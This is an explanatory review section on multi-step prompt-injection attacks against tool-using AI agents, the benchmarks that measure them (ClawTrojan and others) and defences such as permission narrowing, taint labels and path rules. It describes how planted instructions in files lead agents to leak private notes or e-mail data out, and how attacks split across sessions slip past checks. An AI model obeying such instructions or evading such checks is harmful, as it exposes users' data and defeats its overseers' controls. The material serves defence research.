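A test that ends after one request cannot detect an instruction that takes effect later. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ClawTrojan, a benchmark set in a workspace modelled on OpenClaw. It contains 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline cases for measuring false alarms.

In one example, a project note mentions that release reports need a short diagnostic section. A later settings file defines this section as text copied from the user's private notes. Each file looks fairly ordinary by itself, but when the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private text into a shared document.

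ClawTrojan labels the step that plants the instruction, the later harmful step, and the last point at which a defence could still prevent the harm. A tester can use these labels to distinguish a defence that keeps the instruction out of the workspace from one that blocks only the final action and leaves the instruction in place for another attempt.

With GPT-5.4 and no added defence, the attack succeeded at 95.5% of steps, and every malicious step succeeded in 89.1% of chains. These figures need two large qualifications. First, Tan and colleagues ran each attack on GPT-5.4 during construction and repaired those that did not produce the expected result, so high success on that model is partly a product of how they chose the attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no stated part in that selection, so its success rates of 88.0% of steps and 74.3% of chains give a fairer indication. Second, GPT-5.4 also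 served as the judge.

Each step starts from its own prepared copy of the workspace, so a later step can contain the planted instruction even if the agent refused to plant it earlier. The full-chain figure therefore measures how often an agent failed at every step, which is slightly different from how often an uninterrupted attack would succeed if each step had to set up the next. A whole-chain test should also include runs that continue from the state the agent left behind.

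### Which layers remain untested together?

The tests have different strengths, and none combines them all.

| Test | Where the attack enters | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Issues, posts and comments on two websites | Diversion and completion | Browser agents only |
| Wang | Web pages, memory, tool results and PDFs | Four stages across two agents | One kind of task, few runs per case |
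| Zhu and colleagues | Project files, instructions, tools, records and services | Final effects and useful work, with controls on and off | One model, one control changed at a time |
| Lazer and colleagues | Requests, files, memory and messages between agents | Attempts and actual effects | One old, small model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Files, settings, terminal output and archives | Final effects and useful work | Mostly one simple harness |
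| Tan and colleagues | Files, memory, skills and tool results | Planting, later harm and the last chance to stop it | Steps start from prepared copies |

The tests cover configuration, schema and execution more than the other three layers. Network tests mainly cover what an agent can send out. None of the six tests attacks a local service that accepts connections, although the Paperclip and AutoGen Studio attacks did.

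The tests barely cover transport. Lazer and colleagues tested messages containing false claims of identity, but did not comprehensively evaluate credential-based logins. Several tests end when an agent gives away a token, without anyone using it to get into another system. The OpenClaw gateway chain depended on using the token that way.

The six tests cover serialization least. Some poison saved text or memory that a model later reads, but none makes a program rebuild a harmful object from saved data, which is how the LangGraph attack ran code. A system could do well on all six and still be vulnerable to that attack.

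A team could cover more layers by testing Route A from the earlier invented example. The attacker would start with only the ability to post a bug report. The team would record whether the fetching tool contacted the testers' server, whether a fake token arrived there, whether that token changed the approval policy, and whether a harmless marker file appeared on the host. The team would also give the agent a real bug to fix, and would then check its repair.

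Some trials should start in the middle of the chain, for instance by giving the tester a token, so that the later controls are tested even if the current model rarely follows the first instruction. After fixing the leak, the team should run the test again with Route B available.

### Why fixed attacks understate an adaptive attacker

Most of these tests use attacks written in advance. A real attacker can see that an attack has failed and change its wording, where it appears or what it asks the agent to do. An average over a fixed set of attacks can also hide a serious weakness. If ten versions of an attack have an average success rate of 6%, one version might work 60% of the time and the other nine never. An attacker who finds the version that works will keep using it.

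Old attacks become less useful for testing as models learn to recognize them. Tan and colleagues ran two established benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, on GPT-5.4 and recorded no successful attacks in the runs they report. The same model then failed on most steps of ClawTrojan. Even allowing for how they selected the ClawTrojan attacks, GPT-5.4 was clearly still vulnerable to prompt injection.

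A defence can also score well because the benchmark is too easy. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who found that a simple filter reduced attack success to zero on four public benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

Attackers succeed far more often when they adapt to the defence. Wang reports that Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks and defeated all of them, with success rates above 90%. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Dziemian and colleagues on a public competition in which participants found more than 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against each of the 13 models.

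In an adaptive test, the testers should tell the attacker how the defence works and let them revise their attack after each failure. The testers should also report how many attempts the attacker had, because repeated attempts raise the chance of success even when the attacker learns nothing.

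## Which defences hold across layers, and what do they cost?

A check on one component can work as intended and still let an escalation chain through, because it has no record of what happened before the request arrived. Several systems from 2026 address this by keeping information about a request as it moves between components. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every tool call should depend on two such records, one tracing authority from the person who granted it through every agent that passed it on, and the other tracing content from its source to everywhere it has gone. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that the main unsolved problems are enforcing rules at the moment of the call and limiting the combined effects of permitted actions.

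### Authority that can only shrink

When one agent hands work to another, the receiver often gets all the sender's access. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that software outside the model should calculate a smaller set of permissions at each hand-over. In Muruaga's notation, a scope S = (R, A, D, X) lists the permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, along with forbidden combinations of actions X. The software combines the sender's scope with the one that fits the receiver's role:

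S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiver may use only what both scopes permit, and inherits every ban from either.

Each agent also has a damage limit. Every resource gets a score from 0 to 1, based on how many people it affects, how hard a mistake would be to undo and how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.72 for a customer record. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within what remains of the agent's limit. By default, the limit shrinks to 70% of its previous value at each hand-over.

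In this invented example, a user asks for a report on a late project, and the work passes through three hand-overs.

| Holder | Resources | Actions | Damage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Calendar, shared documents, customer records | Read, write, delete, send outside | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator | Calendar, shared documents | Read, write, send outside | 0.70 |
| Research agent | Calendar, shared documents | Read, write | 0.49 |
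| Summarizing agent | Calendar, shared documents | Read | 0.34 |

Suppose a shared document contains a hidden instruction to e-mail the project files to a stranger, and the research agent follows it. The research agent cannot send anything outside, but it could pass the instruction back to the orchestrator, which can. To prevent this, the owner has also banned reading documents and sending data outside in the same session, so once the research agent has read a document, the orchestrator cannot send data outside either.

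In the example, the limits also block legitimate work, because the summarizing agent's limit of 0.34 is too low for it to open the shared document it is supposed to summarize. An owner could choose a smaller reduction. Muruaga proves that no agent can reach more than the agent that appointed it. The proof requires only that limits never rise, so it does not guarantee that any agent's reach is small.

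### How well did narrowing work, and who writes the rules?

Muruaga tested the design as if an attacker already controlled the model. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. On InjecAgent, the software checked prepared attacks against the rules without running a model.

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
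|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting or removing things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Making unwanted changes (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

Theft usually takes two actions, one to read the data and one to send it, so banning that combination stops it. The main gap, shown in the last row, is that many other harms take only one action, which the agent may have permission to perform. On AgentDojo, for example, an attacker could create a false calendar event during a task that allowed the agent to write to the calendar. Muruaga says that preventing such attacks requires a separate check on the arguments of each call.

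Someone has to write these rules, and the study measured part of that work. Each area needed 3 to 9 forbidden pairs and up to 8 forbidden longer sequences, and in the AgentDojo areas someone also had to sort 11 to 32 tools into types. That seems manageable, but a mistake can let many attacks through. Removing a single pair raised data theft on InjecAgent from zero to 39.9%. On a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the set-up classed two data-export tools as tools that only write data. Muruaga did not measure how many hours the rules took or whether another team would have written equally good ones. Muruaga also corrected unworkable policies before the final runs, an advantage that a company facing unfamiliar tasks would not have.

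When the defence refused every action that needed a person's approval, the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions, though a real person might hesitate or approve a harmful one. On a lightly loaded laptop processor, 99% of the defence's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds.

Muruaga also compared the design with Progent, an earlier system that applies rules to individual tool calls. With hand-written rules, Progent also stopped every attack, and agents using it completed slightly more of their legitimate work (88.5% against 86.7% in the office tasks). The AgentDojo results are therefore little evidence that tracking combinations works better than careful rules for single calls.

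The history of actions also ends with the session. An attack succeeded when Muruaga split it so that the agent read the data in one session and sent it in another. The same limitation would apply to instructions that stay in an agent's memory for weeks.

### Labels that follow data

Taint tracking attaches a label to data and copies the label to whatever the data might influence. ActiveSecHarness, a system by Hegelich and colleagues, uses one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. When an agent reads a file, the session keeps its own label or inherits the file's, whichever is stricter, for both secrecy and trustworthiness. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the session's labels in the same way. If a session contains secret data, the agent is not allowed to run arbitrary commands or contact any outside destination.

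In one test, an agent reads a secret and saves an encoded copy in a file called notes.txt. Another agent, which never opened the secret, reads the file and tries to post its contents to an approved website. The file is labelled secret, so reading it marks the second agent's session as secret too, and the harness refuses the request. Encoding the data does not help the attacker because the label stays with the file, whatever its contents.

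This rule would probably also have stopped Meged's leak through download counts, provided that someone had labelled the file that held the secret.

The common objection to labels is that they spread until everything is restricted. An agent that has read one salary figure may later be unable to send an ordinary e-mail. A system therefore needs a way to remove labels, known as declassification. ActiveSecHarness lifts the secret label only after software has removed the secret from the text or a person has explicitly waived the restriction. Cleaning up hidden characters makes the text more trustworthy but does not lift the secret label.

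Hegelich and colleagues measured this problem using 12 five-stage attacks and 12 ordinary programming workflows.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary workflows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action alone | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Simple taint lock | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ActiveSecHarness | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The simple lock stopped an agent from changing anything after it had read outside text or a secret. It therefore rejected every workflow that started with outside material such as a bug report, as much programming work does. This is good evidence that a crude form of taint tracking would be unusable.

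The evidence for ActiveSecHarness is weaker. The researchers built both the system and the tests. Because they tested only 12 attacks, the true success rate could be as low as about 74% despite the perfect score (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). By the same calculation, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 26%. The tests used prepared descriptions of tool calls, so no live agent had to finish a task and no attacker could respond to a refusal.

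The four attacks that the first policy missed are also weaker evidence for tracking sequences than they seem, because only two depended on earlier steps. These were the theft through notes.txt and an attack in which an agent ran a permitted shell after reading an untrusted bug report. Of the other two, one hid a dangerous path inside an archive and one disguised a program as an ordinary file. A policy that inspected the files could have caught both.

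ActiveSecHarness avoids the lock's false alarms partly by trusting an agent's summary of a bug report more than the report itself. After summarizing, the agent may edit files and run isolated tests, but may not use the network or run arbitrary commands. But an injected instruction can survive a summary. In Wang's tests with marked instructions, two models copied the attacker's marker into every summary they saved.

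In a separate test of 132 single-step attacks, ActiveSecHarness blocked 93.9% at first and 100% after the researchers added five rules for attacks it had missed. The lower figure better indicates how it would handle new attacks. The researchers also tried having a small language model approve each call. It blocked every attack but also 98.3% of the ordinary work, though a larger model would probably have blocked less of that work.

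### Rules about the path between tools

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that neither the agent nor the text it reads can override.

SEAgent builds a graph of each request as it runs, with arrows showing how information has passed between users, agents, tools and databases. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is, how private its results are and whether anyone has vetted them. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. One rule blocks any path from unvetted outside content to a tool that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Rules can also leave the decision to the user.

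This approach covers some attacks that a ban on pairs of actions would miss, because a single harmful action can trigger the rule if the agent has just read unvetted text. In tests on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent.

SEAgent's rule might block legitimate requests. In the smart-home attack, injected text swapped a daughter's ID for a stranger's. If the owner had labelled messages as unvetted outside content, the rule would have kept out both the stranger and the daughter. Asking the owner to confirm the ID would work better than blocking every such request.

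Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which contains no attacks. The false alarm rate was zero in tasks that used one or two tools and 5.13% in tasks that used three or more. There were two false alarms, both after the agent consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unvetted. They suggest relabelling it as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would give attackers a way in.

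In another version of the test, which included SEAgent's memory system, SEAgent's average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. The memory system clears the graph after each request and later restores only the relevant entries and the paths they took. This is a sensible way to stop labels from accumulating, but it relies on a language model to choose the right entries.

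Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Ji and colleagues show that they can stop one agent from misusing another in only one case, where a web-browsing agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the door. Their larger test with several agents ran without access rules, so it does not show how much legitimate work the rules would block. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them, which should save effort but still requires someone who understands each tool.

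SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing anything not explicitly permitted. Users can also weaken the rules by choosing to "always allow" a pattern.

### Rejecting a chain before it starts

An owner can also compare the tools' policies before the agent acts. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file reader and a program that sends web requests. Each passes its own security check, but together they can post an internal document to an outside server. The paper also cites tests by Wu and colleagues on 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

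In this system, each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data is, whether that data may leave the organization and which network zones the tool may use. When tools are chained, the software combines their policies by taking the highest sensitivity, keeping every ban and allowing only the network zones that all the tools share. Adding a tool can therefore make the combined policy stricter but never looser. The software rejects the chain if the combined policy is contradictory or would let sensitive data out.

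Checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict in the full set. Suppose one tool may run in the office and test networks, another in the test and cloud networks, and a third in the office and cloud networks. Every pair shares a network, but no network is open to all three, so the software rejects the set.

In clearance mode, the system requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. In taint mode, it allows tools with lower clearance to take part but still does not let sensitive data go outside. The researchers checked every combination of 16 policies covering 32 tools.

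| Combinations checked | Rejected in clearance mode | Rejected in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These figures are shares of all possible combinations, so they suggest how restrictive the system could be but do not show how many attacks it would stop. A system that rejected everything would score 100%. Many coding agents need the command shell, the file reader and web search. Under the policies in the study, clearance mode would not let an agent use the shell and the file reader together, and neither mode would let it combine the file reader with web search.

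Schneider and colleagues argue that wrongly blocking a chain is better than missing a dangerous one, because the owner can correct a bad policy but cannot take back leaked data. That is reasonable, but people tend to switch off controls that get in their way. The researchers suggest splitting long tasks into smaller chains. This helps only if each new chain starts with the sensitivity of the data it receives, which their design permits but does not require. Otherwise, splitting would recreate the gap that Muruaga found between sessions.

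The system also tracks what the agent reads as it works. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents, looks up employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The lookup succeeds, but the session ends when the agent attempts the upload. Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this tracking in three scenarios, but do not test it against live attacks or measure how much useful work the agent completes.

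The study proposes splitting the policy writing between a central security team, which defines the sensitivity levels, and each tool's developers, who describe what the tool does. The developers know their tool best but have a reason to make its policy permissive, so the security team needs to audit what they write. The study does not measure how much work this takes.

### Detecting a suspicious sequence

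Another approach is to look for patterns that resemble an attack, without specifying every forbidden combination. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes a program that would sit between an agent and its MCP servers and assign each call to one of six stages, from reconnaissance to sending data out. The program would use a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from observed events. It would then apply five rules to the last ten calls to detect suspicious progress, such as reading sensitive data and soon afterwards sending it over the network.

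ChainWatch is a design, and nobody has yet measured its detection rate or false alarm rate. The researchers worked through five known attacks by hand. In one, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds the attacker as a payee and transfers money. ChainWatch would warn at the third call and block the fourth. But a customer paying a new supplier could make the same four calls, so false alarms may be a serious problem. An attacker might also avoid detection by spreading the calls over a longer period.

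### What if an attacker targets the checker or goes around it?

A shared checker would replace the separate trust decisions that left OpenClaw vulnerable, but it would also give attackers a single valuable target, much like OpenClaw's gateway.

Muruaga assumes that attackers cannot compromise the checker, its keys or its records. In tests, the checker rejected forged and altered permissions, but this does not show how well it would withstand an attack on a bug in its own code. It also refuses every action if it cannot record evidence, so a failure in the record store would stop all the agents. None of these studies measured how often a checker would fail or how much damage an attacker could do after taking control of it. Muruaga's version has only about 2,500 lines of code, so a thorough review is at least feasible.

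Older tools are another problem because they either have no place to store a label or ignore the labels they receive. A gateway can still check a call before it reaches such a tool, but it does not control what the tool does next. In Cyata's attack on Anthropic's Git server, the final call was only a request to stage a file, and Git then started the attacker's program. A label may also disappear when one tool copies data into an outside service and another later retrieves it.

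The studies mostly avoid this problem through their assumptions. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source, and Hegelich and colleagues limit their guarantee to channels that their own software controls. No one tested how many labels a company's existing mix of tools would preserve. Until someone does, it seems wise to keep tools that discard labels away from secret data and to treat their output as untrusted.

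### Which layer stopped the attack?

An owner who adds one of these defences needs to know whether it has any effect. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) replaces the single attack success rate with four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task |
| B | The model began the attack but stopped by itself |
| C | The model carried out the attack, but the software around it blocked the effect |
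| D | The attack succeeded |

In the invented test with 100 bug reports, 70 attacks would count as A or B, 24 as C and 6 as D. A large share of C means the owner depends heavily on the harness, even if few attacks succeed. Han collects the evidence by recording all traffic between the agent and the model at a point that neither the agent nor the attacker can alter.

Han applied the method to 1,000 cases, using three agents with five models each. Han tuned the attacks to produce a mix of outcomes, so the shares are not estimates of how safe these agents are.

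The tests also revealed a simpler use for labels. One agent's models refused far more attacks than those of the other two, so Han tested how agents mark incoming content. Models recognized attacks markedly better when the agent attached a note about the source and trustworthiness of messages, tool results and memories before passing them on. This requires no list of forbidden combinations, but the model can ignore the note, so it cannot replace a check outside the model.
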